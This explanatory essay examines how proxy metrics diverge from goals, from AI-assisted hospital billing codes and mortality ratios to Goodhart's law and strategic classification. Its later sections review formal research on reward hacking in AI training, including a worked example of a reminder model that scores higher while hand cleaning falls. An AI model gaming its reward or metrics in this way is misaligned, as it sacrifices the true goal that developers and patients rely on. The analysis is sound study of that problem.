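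The companies that make these tools advertise the extra revenue. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, describe how vendors first sold scribes as a way to save doctors time, and how scribes then became a source of income as well. Ambience Healthcare announced in July 2025 that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a study of clinicians' online accounts, clinicians said that billing rules and productivity incentives influenced how AI-written notes were organised and reviewed.

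Fuller notes raise other payments too. Insurers pay for an office visit according to its level of complexity, from 1 to 5, and a detailed note helps to justify a higher level. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to run the public scheme for their members, and pays more for members with more recorded illnesses. Doctors benefit from the extra money only if their contracts give them a share. Insurers therefore have reasons to object to intensive coding when it raises what they pay for visits, but to encourage it in Medicare Advantage.

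### How coding changes a mortality ratio

Coding also affects quality scores. A hospital that takes very ill patients can have more deaths than one that takes healthier patients, even if it gives better care. To allow for this, raters divide the number of deaths by the number expected for such patients. They calculate the expected number by adding up each patient's risk of dying, which a statistical model estimates partly from the coded diagnoses.

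Suppose a hospital has 100 deaths and 100 expected deaths, a ratio of 1.00. It then starts recording kidney disease in 500 patients whose charts had not mentioned it, and the model raises each patient's predicted risk of death by two percentage points. Expected deaths rise by 10, to 110. The ratio falls to 100/110, or 0.91, so the hospital appears to have 9% fewer deaths than expected, even though the same number of patients died.

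Something like this seems to have happened at Robert Packer Hospital in rural Pennsylvania. Raut and colleagues describe a cardiology service whose ratio was 1.40, meaning 40% more deaths than expected, although the hospital had found no fault in its care. A chart review found illnesses that doctors had recorded vaguely or not at all. For example, some patients' blood tests showed acute kidney injury, but doctors hadn't written the diagnosis in their notes. In July 2025 the hospital began training junior doctors to document the conditions that affect the ratio, with senior colleagues and documentation specialists checking their notes. Over the next six months the ratio was 0.97. The share of patients with a recorded complication or comorbidity rose from 41% to 49%.

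Raut and colleagues state that neither care nor actual mortality changed. If so, expected deaths must have risen by about 44%, which is a large increase to result from eight more patients in every hundred having a recorded complication. They give no count of deaths, and they list the lack of direct outcome measurements among the study's limitations. Chance may have contributed. The ratio fell from 1.72 in July 2024 to 0.75 in July 2025, the programme's first month, when the training was unlikely to have had its full effect. The service admitted about 180 patients a month, so a few more or fewer deaths would change a monthly ratio substantially.

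The programme looks more like honest correction than gaming, because the chart review found real omissions. But the ratio would have fallen just as far if the doctors had recorded illnesses that their patients didn't have. The programme relied on people rather than AI, though Raut and colleagues suggest that automated prompts could help to sustain it. There is probably plenty for such prompts to find. *Improving Quality Metrics in Neurosurgery*, a review of three years of spinal surgery charts, found room for better documentation in every year, and the missing details changed how long the hospital's patients were expected to stay. (Prediction models trained on billing records may absorb the same errors.)

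### The insurers' evidence

The most detailed evidence that hospitals are coding more aggressively comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of insurers that together cover about one in three Americans. Its March brief, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), analysed private insurance claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025. It covered only DRGs with tiers, and counted a stay as complex if the hospital had coded it above the lowest tier. It first examined whether complex stays had become more common at all hospitals or mainly at certain ones.

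They then examined whether treatment had increased along with the diagnoses. They looked at childbirth and one secondary diagnosis, anaemia after heavy bleeding, which doctors often treat with a blood transfusion. Transfusions are easy to identify in claims.

| Hospitals | What the claims recorded | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10% with the largest rise in complex stays | Complex stays | 46.8% | 59.8% |
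| The other 90% | Complex stays | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Anaemia codes grew by over 30% | Anaemia, share of maternity stays | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Anaemia codes grew by over 30% | Transfusion, share of maternity stays | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia codes grew by 30% or less | Anaemia, share of maternity stays | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Anaemia codes grew by 30% or less | Transfusion, share of maternity stays | 1.1% | 1.1% |

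In the hospitals where anaemia codes grew fastest, 8.3 more mothers in every 100 had the diagnosis, but only 0.4 more had a transfusion. Wennberg and colleagues call this mismatch "discordant care" and take it as a sign that coding changed more than patients' health did.

One Blue Cross insurer audited the charts of maternity patients at a hospital system that was among the largest outliers in the country. The share of maternity stays coded with this anaemia there had risen from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. If those cases were typical, fewer than five of every 100 mothers had the condition, but the system recorded it in more than 23.

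The audit is the brief's strongest evidence of gaming, because it compared the codes with patients' charts and not just with other billing data. But the brief gives neither the number of cases nor the criteria, the insurer worked with its own obstetrician, and the results for such an extreme outlier may not apply elsewhere. The audit also does not show whether a person or a program proposed the diagnoses.

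BCBSA has published several estimates of the cost. Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to coding intensity. They estimate that the anaemia code alone added $22 million over the study period, but BCBSA's public summary, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, gives the same sum for a single year. In a press release, BCBSA suggested that aggressive AI-enabled coding might account for $663 million of inpatient spending nationwide and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending. The brief analysed only inpatient claims, so it does not support the outpatient figure.

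In September 2026, BCBSA estimated that more intensive coding had cost its member companies an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that secondary conditions accounted for $653 million of this. The companies cover over 100 million people, so the total comes to less than $5 per person a year.

The September analysis examined major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% and diagnoses of excess acid in the body by 33%. According to BCBSA, anaemia diagnoses did not bring more transfusions here either. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes the association as saying that such secondary diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", which makes them easy for software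 to detect. This fits excess acid, which shows up in a blood test, better than partial blockage, which doctors usually diagnose from symptoms and scans. Partial blockage codes rose faster, so software that searches blood tests is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Was it AI?

Wennberg and colleagues did not know which of the hospitals in their data used AI. They relied on surveys showing that the tools were spreading. In one survey of 43 non-profit health systems in late 2024, 60% were testing or using ambient scribes and 45% automated coding. The researchers also listed vendors' press releases and case studies, one of which credits a coding tool with $5.3 million a year in new revenue at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences. This evidence shows that some hospitals bought AI and that vendors think it increases billing, but not that the hospitals with the steepest rises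 were the ones using it. DHInsights, a health technology publication, reasonably calls the connection suggestive rather than definitive.

The timing also counts against the AI explanation. Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022–2023 as a baseline period, before hospitals had adopted much AI. But in the 10% of hospitals with the largest rise, the share of complex stays had already risen from 46.8% to 54.2% by the last quarter of 2023, more than half of the total increase. Even if the baseline covers only the year to March 2023, the share rose 3.5 percentage points during it.

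Coding intensity was rising long before these tools existed. The brief itself cites a study of 2012–2016 in which hospitals coded more major complications and received higher payments without a matching increase in how ill their patients were. It also cites a federal investigation that found a steady move towards more expensive Medicare stays between 2014 and 2019. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs* reports that spending on a blood disorder in new mothers rose by over $2.6 million between 2021 and 2024 while treatment stayed roughly flat. AI might have accelerated the existing trend.

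Wennberg and colleagues also conclude that the top 10% of hospitals drove much of the overall rise, but this is true only if those hospitals are unusually large. If all hospitals had the same number of stays, the top 10% would have contributed 1.3 points to the overall rise (a tenth of 13) and the rest about 3.8 (nine-tenths of 4.2). The top 10% would then account for only about a quarter of the rise. They would need nearly a quarter of all stays to account for half of it.

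The way the researchers chose these groups exaggerates the contrast. Any group picked because its figures rose the most will include some hospitals that rose by chance. Hospitals needed only 500 admissions over three years to be included, or about 42 a quarter, and with numbers that small the share of complex stays can easily swing by ten points between quarters. But chance alone would probably not produce the group's fairly steady climb over twelve quarters.

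Both fast-growing groups also started below the rest, so some of their growth may have been catching up. Hospitals with fast-rising anaemia codes began at 4.0%, compared with about 8% at the others. If 8% is roughly the correct rate, half of their rise corrected earlier under-coding and the other half was over-coding. But the correct rate is unknown, and the slower-growing hospitals could also be over-coding or under-coding.

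Transfusion is an imperfect check on whether the anaemia was real. Doctors can treat milder cases with iron or just monitor them, and US coding rules let hospitals report a secondary diagnosis that required only evaluation or monitoring. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer’s Perspective*, a critique for people who work in hospital billing, argues that BCBSA misunderstands these rules and the DRG system. It is right that a hospital can legitimately bill for a condition it did not treat. Transfusions also rose by about half, from a very low base, in the hospitals with fast-rising anaemia codes, while staying level elsewhere.

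Still, sicker patients don't easily explain the final figures. By early 2025 the two groups of maternity hospitals had almost the same transfusion rate, 1.2% and 1.1%, but one group was coding anaemia about 50% more often than the other. The most likely explanation is that the group coding more anaemia was recording much milder cases, and the audit suggests that some hospitals were recording cases that did not qualify. That would be good evidence of higher coding intensity, whether or not AI caused it.

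BCBSA's members would pay less if hospitals coded less, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It does concede part of the argument. Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, quotes Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, who accepted that there may be "an element of correct coding" but thought that upcoding with the help of technology was more likely. (Upcoding means billing for a more serious condition or a more complex service than the facts support.)

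### The hospitals' reply

Hospitals argue that their patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (August 2026) points to an ageing population, more chronic disease and simpler treatments moving out of hospital. It also notes that changes in coding rules have led providers to report more specific diagnoses. On this view, AI helps staff code accurately, while people check the results and remain legally responsible for them.

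The movement of simpler cases out of inpatient care could explain much of the rise in the share of complex stays. Suppose a hospital has 100 inpatients, 50 of them complex. If eight of the simple cases become day surgery, the hospital has 92 inpatients and the complex share rises to 54%, with no change in anyone's diagnosis. This increase is about as large as the one among the 90% of hospitals with slower growth. Wennberg and colleagues would have counted it as coding intensity, because their cost estimate attributes every shift towards complex stays to coding. Their estimate is therefore too high if inpatients really did become sicker on average.

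Childbirth is different, because very few American births have moved out of hospital. Ageing also cannot easily explain why the share of all admissions with an anaemia code rose from 5.8% to 10.9% at the audited hospital system but only from 4.5% to 5.1% at other hospitals in the same market.

The AHA also cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick a hospital's patients are. But hospitals' own codes determine that index, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. Data that hospitals do not code for payment, such as laboratory results or survival after discharge, would be much more convincing evidence that patients are sicker.

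The AHA also argues that insurers do the same thing. It cites an official estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans, and it accuses insurers of describing their members as sick when the government pays them and as healthy when hospitals bill them. This is a fair criticism of insurers' motives, but it doesn't explain the anaemia codes. Bot Mutiny reports that when BCBSA published its September estimate, the AHA replied that the analysis "lacks the context needed" to assess the tools' effects.

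Providers and software companies argue more convincingly that old records were incomplete. Dai and colleagues agree that busy clinicians often leave out long-standing conditions or understate how difficult a decision was. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that vendors see their tools as correcting years of under-documentation. HFMA (2026), an association for health care finance professionals, cites an expert on the providers' side who takes the same view of the BCBSA data. The Pennsylvania and spinal surgery charts support this argument, since both had real gaps.

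Under-documentation explains why codes can rise without more treatment, because patients may already have been receiving the right treatment. It doesn't explain codes for conditions that patients did not have. Both kinds of code can appear in the same hospital, and even in the same chart, if a tool finds a missed case of kidney disease and also suggests anaemia based on one borderline blood test.

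Some people on the insurers' side accept that the new diagnoses may be real. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which assesses digital health products, held a workshop for hospitals, insurers, developers and officials in January 2026. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) quotes a participant from a health plan who thought patients had become sicker and AI was recording more of their illness. Participants concluded that AI was increasing billing intensity, which would raise costs even if the codes were accurate. PHTI's evidence came partly from BCBSA and from a vendor's study, so the conclusion does not independently confirm either.

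### What independent researchers found

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about AI because the researchers knew exactly which doctors got it and when. They studied outpatient visits at UCSF Health, the University of California San Francisco's health system, between January 2023 and April 2025. Their main analysis covered 1.2 million visits to 1,565 doctors, of whom 698 adopted one of two AI scribes. The researchers work at the same university, so they are independent of insurers and vendors but not of providers.

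They compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change over the same period among doctors who had not adopted a scribe. This method removes any rise in billing that affected both groups, which the BCBSA analysis could not do. The method works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the scribes. Their billing moved in parallel before adoption, which makes this more plausible.

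Holmgren and colleagues measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare assigns to each service and converts into dollars.

| Outcome | Change with an AI scribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RVUs per visit | +0.04 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| RVUs per doctor per week | +1.81 | 0.86 to 2.75 |
| Visits per doctor per week | +0.80 | 0.05 to 1.56 |
| Share of claims with a denial | No difference detected | |

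The rise per visit is small. Moving an office visit up one level is worth roughly one RVU, so an average gain of 0.04 equals about one visit in 25 moving up a level. Most of the extra weekly billing probably came from seeing more patients, which is real work, rather than from more intensive coding. The doctors in the sample averaged around ten visits a week, so an extra 0.04 RVUs per visit would add about 0.4 RVUs a week, less than a quarter of the 1.81 increase. This estimate is rough because adopters may have been busier than average.

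The weekly gain was worth about $3,044 per doctor per year at Medicare's 2025 rates. Vendors' figures are much higher. Wennberg and colleagues cite a company that claims $13,000 per clinician per year, and PHTI cites a study of another company's scribe that found an average of $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year. Dai and colleagues report results, published by the scribe's vendor, from Riverside Health in Virginia, where doctors' RVUs rose by 11% and the number of diagnoses per visit that count towards risk scores rose by 14%. Hospitals and software may differ this much, but vendors also have an incentive to publicise their best customers.

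Holmgren and colleagues could not determine whether the additional billing reflected more services, more accurate coding or upcoding. Denials did not increase, but this is only weak evidence that the codes were right, since an insurer may pay an inflated claim without noticing. The doctors also chose whether and when to use the scribe, so the keenest users may have differed from their colleagues in ways the comparison did not account for.

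The study is stronger evidence than anything from insurers or hospitals that AI itself can raise billing, and it suggests that the effect on visits is modest. It provides little evidence about inpatient stays, where a single diagnosis can move an admission into a higher tier, or about tools that search charts for missing diagnoses. A similar comparison of hospitals before and after they installed coding software that also reviewed their charts would test BCBSA's claim much more directly.

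### What happens when insurers respond

Insurers are already acting before better evidence is available. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began lowering many claims for level 4 and 5 visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. The AHA objects that some insurers make such cuts without reading the medical record and often reverse them on appeal. According to PHTI, several insurers have since paused, delayed or withdrawn similar policies after opposition from providers and regulators.

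Broad cuts also affect hospitals and doctors who never coded more intensively. PHTI warns that those without AI tools, who tend to be smaller, more rural and independent, could lose income to offset other providers' gains. They would then have a financial reason to buy the software, even if their records were already accurate.

Insurers and the government set current prices when hospitals recorded fewer illnesses per patient. If every hospital records more and the price of each tier doesn't come down, spending rises even if every new code is correct. Participants in PHTI's workshop generally supported lowering prices for this reason. Once most hospitals recorded more illness, raters would also have to update the model that predicts deaths for mortality ratios. A hospital that hadn't changed its recording practices would then look worse, even if its care was the same.

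## Why does pursuing a proxy pull it away from the goal?

A proxy measure can diverge from its goal with or without gaming. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, all of which can affect a hospital at once. Regressional effects arise because selecting for high scores also selects for large errors. Extremal effects appear when a score reaches values at which its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Causal effects occur when the people pursuing the goal alter that relationship through their actions. Adversarial effects come from other people with different goals.

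### Choosing the best-looking ward

A hospital group ranks its wards by hand hygiene score so that it can learn from the best. Each ward's score is its true hygiene plus an error, because some sensors overcount and others undercount. We measure everything from the average, so an average ward has a true hygiene of 0. We assume the errors also average 0, are unrelated to true hygiene, and follow the same bell curve as true hygiene.

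A ward's score is the sum of its true hygiene and an error, which have the same distribution. If the score is 2, each is expected to have contributed equally, so the group should expect the ward's true hygiene to be 1, half as far above average as its score.

The same reasoning works for other amounts of error. If variance measures how widely a quantity is spread, then for bell curves:

expected goal = score × variance of goal ÷ (variance of goal + variance of error)

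The ward's expected hygiene would be only 0.5 if the error variance were three times as large as the goal's, and the full 2 if there were no error. If the two variances are equal and one unit is the standard deviation of true hygiene, there is about an 8% chance that this high-scoring ward is really worse than average.

If the errors are independent from year to year, the ward's score will probably fall to about 1 next year even if its hygiene doesn't change. This effect requires no cheating, and it may also explain part of the fall in infections reported for BioVigil's badges. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. But it is fairly mild, because the top-scoring ward still probably has better hygiene than one chosen at random.

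### Going beyond the usual range

Extremal effects can do more damage. Among people with diabetes whose blood sugar is too high, lower readings usually go with fewer complications. A clinic could fit a straight line to these patients' records and conclude that lower is always better. But very low blood sugar can cause seizures, coma and death. An algorithm that kept pushing readings down would eventually reach levels where the line's predictions were badly wrong.

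Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this problem. In one, the model is too simple, and its error is negligible in the usual range but large outside it. In the other, the relationship changes at some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In either case, more records from ordinary patients may not help much, because the problem begins outside the range those records cover.

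### Acting on the measure

A hospital can also weaken a measure by changing whatever links it to the goal. Perhaps well-staffed wards both use more gel and have fewer infections. If the hospital fully staffs every ward, infections may fall, but gel use will become a worse guide to which wards have a problem, because differences in staffing were part of what linked gel use to infections.

Other interventions improve the measure without helping anyone. A hospital that counts readmissions to learn whether its patients recovered could lower the count by treating returning patients in an observation unit without formally admitting them, even if just as many came back. Administrators can also change a measure directly, for example by exempting missed hand cleanings from the hand-hygiene rule.

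Adversarial effects require a second party. Paying hospitals more for sicker patients gave them a reason to search harder for diagnoses, so their records came to reflect the searching as well as the illness. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them.

A seller can game a buyer's metric even if the buyer offers no bonus for a high score. For example, if a device maker knows that hospitals choose badges by their accuracy in a simulated ward, it can sell the version that does best in simulation, whether or not it works best with real patients.

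This classification does not show how common each mechanism is, and real cases mix them. BCBSA's group of hospitals with the largest rises in complex stays probably included some whose rise was due to chance and some that were responding to payment.

### Effort moves to the measured task

Measuring one part of a job can also make the rest of it worse, even if the measure is accurate and nobody fakes anything. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard economic model of this problem. It was motivated partly by proposals to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression.

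In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks. The employer benefits from all of them but can measure only some, often inaccurately, and can tie pay only to what it measures. The worker weighs the pay against the burden of the effort. Two assumptions are especially important. The first is that the tasks compete, so attention to one makes attention to the others more burdensome. The second is that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it however the employer asks.

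For example, a nurse is willing to give ten hours of attention a week to two tasks, completing a scored checklist and watching for patients who are getting worse. Because both are essential, we can model the value of the care as the product of the hours spent on each. On a fixed salary, the nurse splits the time equally, as the hospital has asked, and the value is 5 × 5 = 25.

The hospital then adds a bonus for the checklist. An hour on the checklist is no more tiring than an hour of watching and now pays better, so the nurse spends every working hour on it and works two extra hours. Checklist work rises from 5 hours to 12, but the value of the care falls to 12 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in a case like this, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

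The example is extreme, since few nurses would stop watching their patients for a small bonus. When the nurse would shift only some effort, the model gives a more moderate rule. If risk is not a concern, the best bonus for an extra hour on the measured task is:

value of that hour − (value of an hour on the unmeasured task × hours displaced)

If an hour of checklist work is worth $30, an hour of watching patients is worth $40, and each hour on the checklist displaces half an hour of watching, the bonus should be $10. If it displaces a full hour, the bonus should be minus $10, meaning the hospital should discourage checklist work. But tasks can support each other. A nurse who goes to the bedside to complete a checklist may notice that the patient looks worse, and then the bonus should be more than $30. Whether a hygiene score harms other care therefore depends on whether hand cleaning competes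 with that care, which can vary by ward.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their framework can also cover people who manipulate the measure itself. If manipulation wastes resources, the best bonus balances that waste against the real work the bonus encourages. Some gaming is therefore a reason to weaken the incentive, but not necessarily to remove it.

Healthcare Economist, a blog, applies the model to insurers that pay doctors and hospitals for measured quality. These insurers cannot observe much of what matters, such as bedside manner, and the model explains why attention might shift away from such things. But the model assumes that people's preferences are fixed, so it predicts that effort will return to its old pattern once a bonus ends. It therefore cannot account for incentives crowding out motivation, which may have happened in the nine US hospital units that stopped monitoring.

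*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the same model to AI. It assumes that quality has several dimensions, that developers score only some of them, that training works, and that the AI system has limited resources. It proves that the system will then put less effort into the unscored dimensions than its developers want, and concludes that reward hacking is a structural problem, not a bug developers can fix.

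That conclusion may sound worse than it is. Take software that drafts consultation notes, whose developers value completeness and readability equally but score only completeness. Suppose the score drives half of the software's behaviour and the developers' real aims drive the other half. Completeness then counts twice as much as readability. If quality on each dimension grows with the square root of effort, the software puts 80% of its effort into completeness and 20% into readability. Despite this imbalance, total quality is only about 5% below the best possible. Wang and Huang also compare the system with an ideal one rather than with itself before training, so their theorem does not show that training made anything worse.

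### Changing a cause or changing a signal

Computer scientists study a similar problem called strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that sorts people or things into categories, such as members who qualify for an insurance discount and members who don't. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats classification as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule. Contestant sees it and can change the features the rule examines, and will do so if acceptance is worth more than the money or effort the change takes. Jury wants its decision to be correct for Contestant's original features.

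In one example, a school finds that children from homes with many books do well, so it admits students based on the number of books in their homes. Parents respond by filling the attic with books that nobody reads.

A health insurer could have the same trouble with a discount for members whose phones count 8,000 steps a day. If every member can add up to 1,500 false steps by shaking the phone, and adding more isn't worth the effort, anyone who walks at least 6,500 steps can get the discount. An insurer that expects this can raise the threshold to 9,500, which only members who walk at least 8,000 steps can reach. The rule is accurate again, but members who walk 8,000 steps now have to shake their phones or walk further to get the discount.

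Hardt and colleagues show how to find a nearly optimal rule when the costs of changing features have a fairly simple form. For general costs, the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. They do not consider secrecy a robust alternative, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from the results. The staff in northern England, for example, learned what turned a badge green.

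The game treats every change as gaming, which is an important limitation for health care. A member who responds to the discount by walking more has become healthier, which was the point of the discount. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes how the rule classifies someone but not the true outcome, from improvement, which changes both. To encourage improvement, a rule should reward features that cause the outcome, like walking, rather than features that only signal it, like the number on a phone.

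It can be hard to tell which features are causes. *Gaming Helps!* (2020) cites a proof that designing incentives for improvement is at least as hard as working out cause and effect in general. It also suggests that people's responses to a rule can help reveal the causes. If wards double their dispenser use and infections stay the same, the hospital has some evidence about causes, but it still has to find out whether the extra presses were fake or hand hygiene was never the main problem.

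Gaming is tempting when it is the easier way to raise a score. The model in *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) assumes that real improvement takes more effort than gaming. This assumption fits the mortality ratio, since recording another diagnosis is much easier than saving a life. It fits the English badges less well, because staff often gamed those out of distrust rather than to save effort.

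Read literally, the causal definition of gaming also covers honest corrections. When a hospital records a patient's kidney disease for the first time, the patient's category changes but their health does not, so the definition counts this as gaming even though the record is now more accurate. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* acknowledges that calling something gaming or improvement often involves a moral judgement. In the dispute over coding, much of that judgement depends on whether the new diagnosis is true.

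### When is a reward hackable?

A model in training can hack its reward without having motives, so we need a definition of reward hacking that does not depend on them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proposed the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It concerns policies, the rules by which a system chooses actions. A policy is deterministic if it always chooses the same action in the same situation, and stochastic if it leaves some choices to chance, such as sending a reminder with 70% probability.

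A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the proxy reward while worsening performance on the true goal. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. A reward that counts both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no plan can then score higher than another while cleaning fewer rooms.

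This safety disappears once the robot's choices can involve chance. For example, one policy might always clean only the bedroom, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten.

| Policy | Average proxy reward (attic and bedroom) | Average number of clean rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the bedroom only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and the attic 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1.9 |

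The reward now favours the policy that cleans fewer rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all stochastic policies are available, every proxy is hackable in a similar way unless it is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same reward, or it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Adjusting a stochastic policy can shift these frequencies slightly in any feasible direction. Unless the proxy and the goal always rise and fall together, one of these small shifts will raise the proxy and lower the goal.

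The theorem does not apply to every restricted set of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that if a hospital lets its software choose only among ten fixed reminder schedules, some useful, imperfect proxy will be unhackable, though the hospital may not have chosen that proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified a mild extra condition that this result needs, but the result for all stochastic policies is unaffected. The theorem still holds under some natural restrictions, such as allowing only policies that score close to the maximum or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

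The fact that a proxy is hackable also does not show that training will go wrong. A hackable proxy has at least one harmful switch, meaning a change from one policy to another that raises the proxy but lowers the goal. The harm may be tiny, though, or training may never find that switch. Developers might also stop training while the proxy and the goal are still rising together. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that knowing a proxy is hackable does not tell us whether the resulting policy will be beneficial or detrimental.

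A reward can be harmful without being hacked. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on training and finds that some can help. Others can do harm. For example, a mediocre reward for a bad output can make a model stall at that output for a while before it improves.

### Doing worse than ordinary behaviour

Nearly every practical proxy is hackable by Skalse's definition, which therefore does not help developers tell a dangerous proxy from a tolerable one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition closer to the way people choose measures. They start from a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. A reward qualifies as a proxy only if it is positively correlated with the true goal under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the true goal than the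 base policy.

The hand hygiene reminders described earlier show how this works. Staff would clean their hands unprompted on 60 of 100 occasions, and a reminder would get them to do so on one in four of the other 40. The model earns a point whenever someone cleans their hands after a reminder. In this example, the base policy sends reminders at random.

| Who gets the 40 reminders | Points | Occasions on which hands are cleaned |
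|---|---|---|
| People chosen at random (base policy) | 28 | 64 |
| Only people who would have forgotten | 10 | 70 |
| Only people about to clean their hands anyway | 40 | 60 |

Under the base policy, staff clean their hands on all 28 occasions that earn a point and on half of the other 72. Points correlate with hand cleaning, so a developer could reasonably adopt them as the reward. But a model trained to maximize points will remind people who don't need reminding. Its score rises from 28 to 40 while hand cleanings fall from 64 to 60, which is reward hacking under Laidlaw's definition.

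Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the baseline. If the ward had no reminders before, the trained model would leave hand cleaning at 60. That would not count as reward hacking, although the hospital would have bought a useless product. Laidlaw and colleagues accept this result because they do not think every mediocre outcome should count as hacking. For a hospital, the obvious baseline is usually the care it provided before it installed the system.

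Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how much can go wrong. If gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then:

gain on the goal ≥ (gain on the proxy − √(1 − r²) × D) ÷ r

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the goal under the base policy, and D measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. (D is the square root of the chi-squared divergence between how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action in it.) With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a D of 1, the goal must improve by at least 0.5. If D is 2, the formula gives −0.25, so the goal may still improve but is no longer guaranteed to.

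The formula offers no protection if the new policy does things that the base policy never did. This fits the extremal mechanism, in which a relationship seen in ordinary behaviour can fail outside it. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in several simulations, including one of patients with diabetes.

### When optimising a proxy is harmless

An imperfect proxy can still be worth pursuing. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines what happens to the goal as someone selects ever higher values of the proxy, and distinguishes four outcomes.

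| Outcome | What happens as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The goal approaches its maximum, and the proxy remains correlated with it |
| Benign | The goal approaches its maximum, although its correlation with the proxy disappears among the cases selected |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls towards its minimum |

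The wards at the start of this section show the benign outcome. Their errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to true hygiene, and a ward's expected hygiene is always half its score, so wards with higher scores are better on average. Among the highest-scoring wards, the score is a poor guide to which is better, but the group still does well by choosing from them.

When errors are rare but very large, stricter selection can lead to a worse choice. Suppose ten of 1,000 wards have broken counters that always show 100%, while every other ward scores lower. If the group studies the top 100 wards, 90 of them will have working counters and mostly good hygiene. If it studies only the top ten, all of them will have broken counters and only average hygiene.

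In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had already proved that such errors can reverse the relationship between proxy and goal among the top scores. They suggest that when extreme errors are common enough, even a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal may not justify selecting fewer than about the top half of scores. They call this reversal a strong effect, whereas Majka and El-Mhamdi use that term only when the goal itself falls towards its minimum.

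The strong outcome in Majka and El-Mhamdi's analysis occurs when the cases with the lowest true values have the largest errors. Gaming could easily produce this pattern. If the wards with the worst hygiene are under the most pressure and fake the most hand cleanings, they may get the highest scores.

Even bell-curve errors can be unsafe in that situation. Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign result assumes that the goal varies more than the error. If the error has four times the goal's variance and a correlation of −0.75 with the goal, their formula implies that a ward scoring 2 units above average should be expected to have hygiene half a unit below average.

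These results describe scores that can rise without limit, whereas a compliance rate stops at 100%, so they are only a rough guide for a hospital. To apply them, a hospital would also need to know how large the biggest errors are and whether they are concentrated on the worst wards. It cannot learn either from the scores alone, so it would have to check some of its highest-scoring wards by another method.

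## What do simulated patients and epidemics show?

A hospital usually can't tell how much of the true goal an algorithm has sacrificed for a better score, but researchers can measure this in a simulator. They write both the goal and the proxy metric as formulas, train a policy on the proxy alone, and calculate how well it did on the goal. They can also let a policy fail badly, which nobody could responsibly do with real patients.

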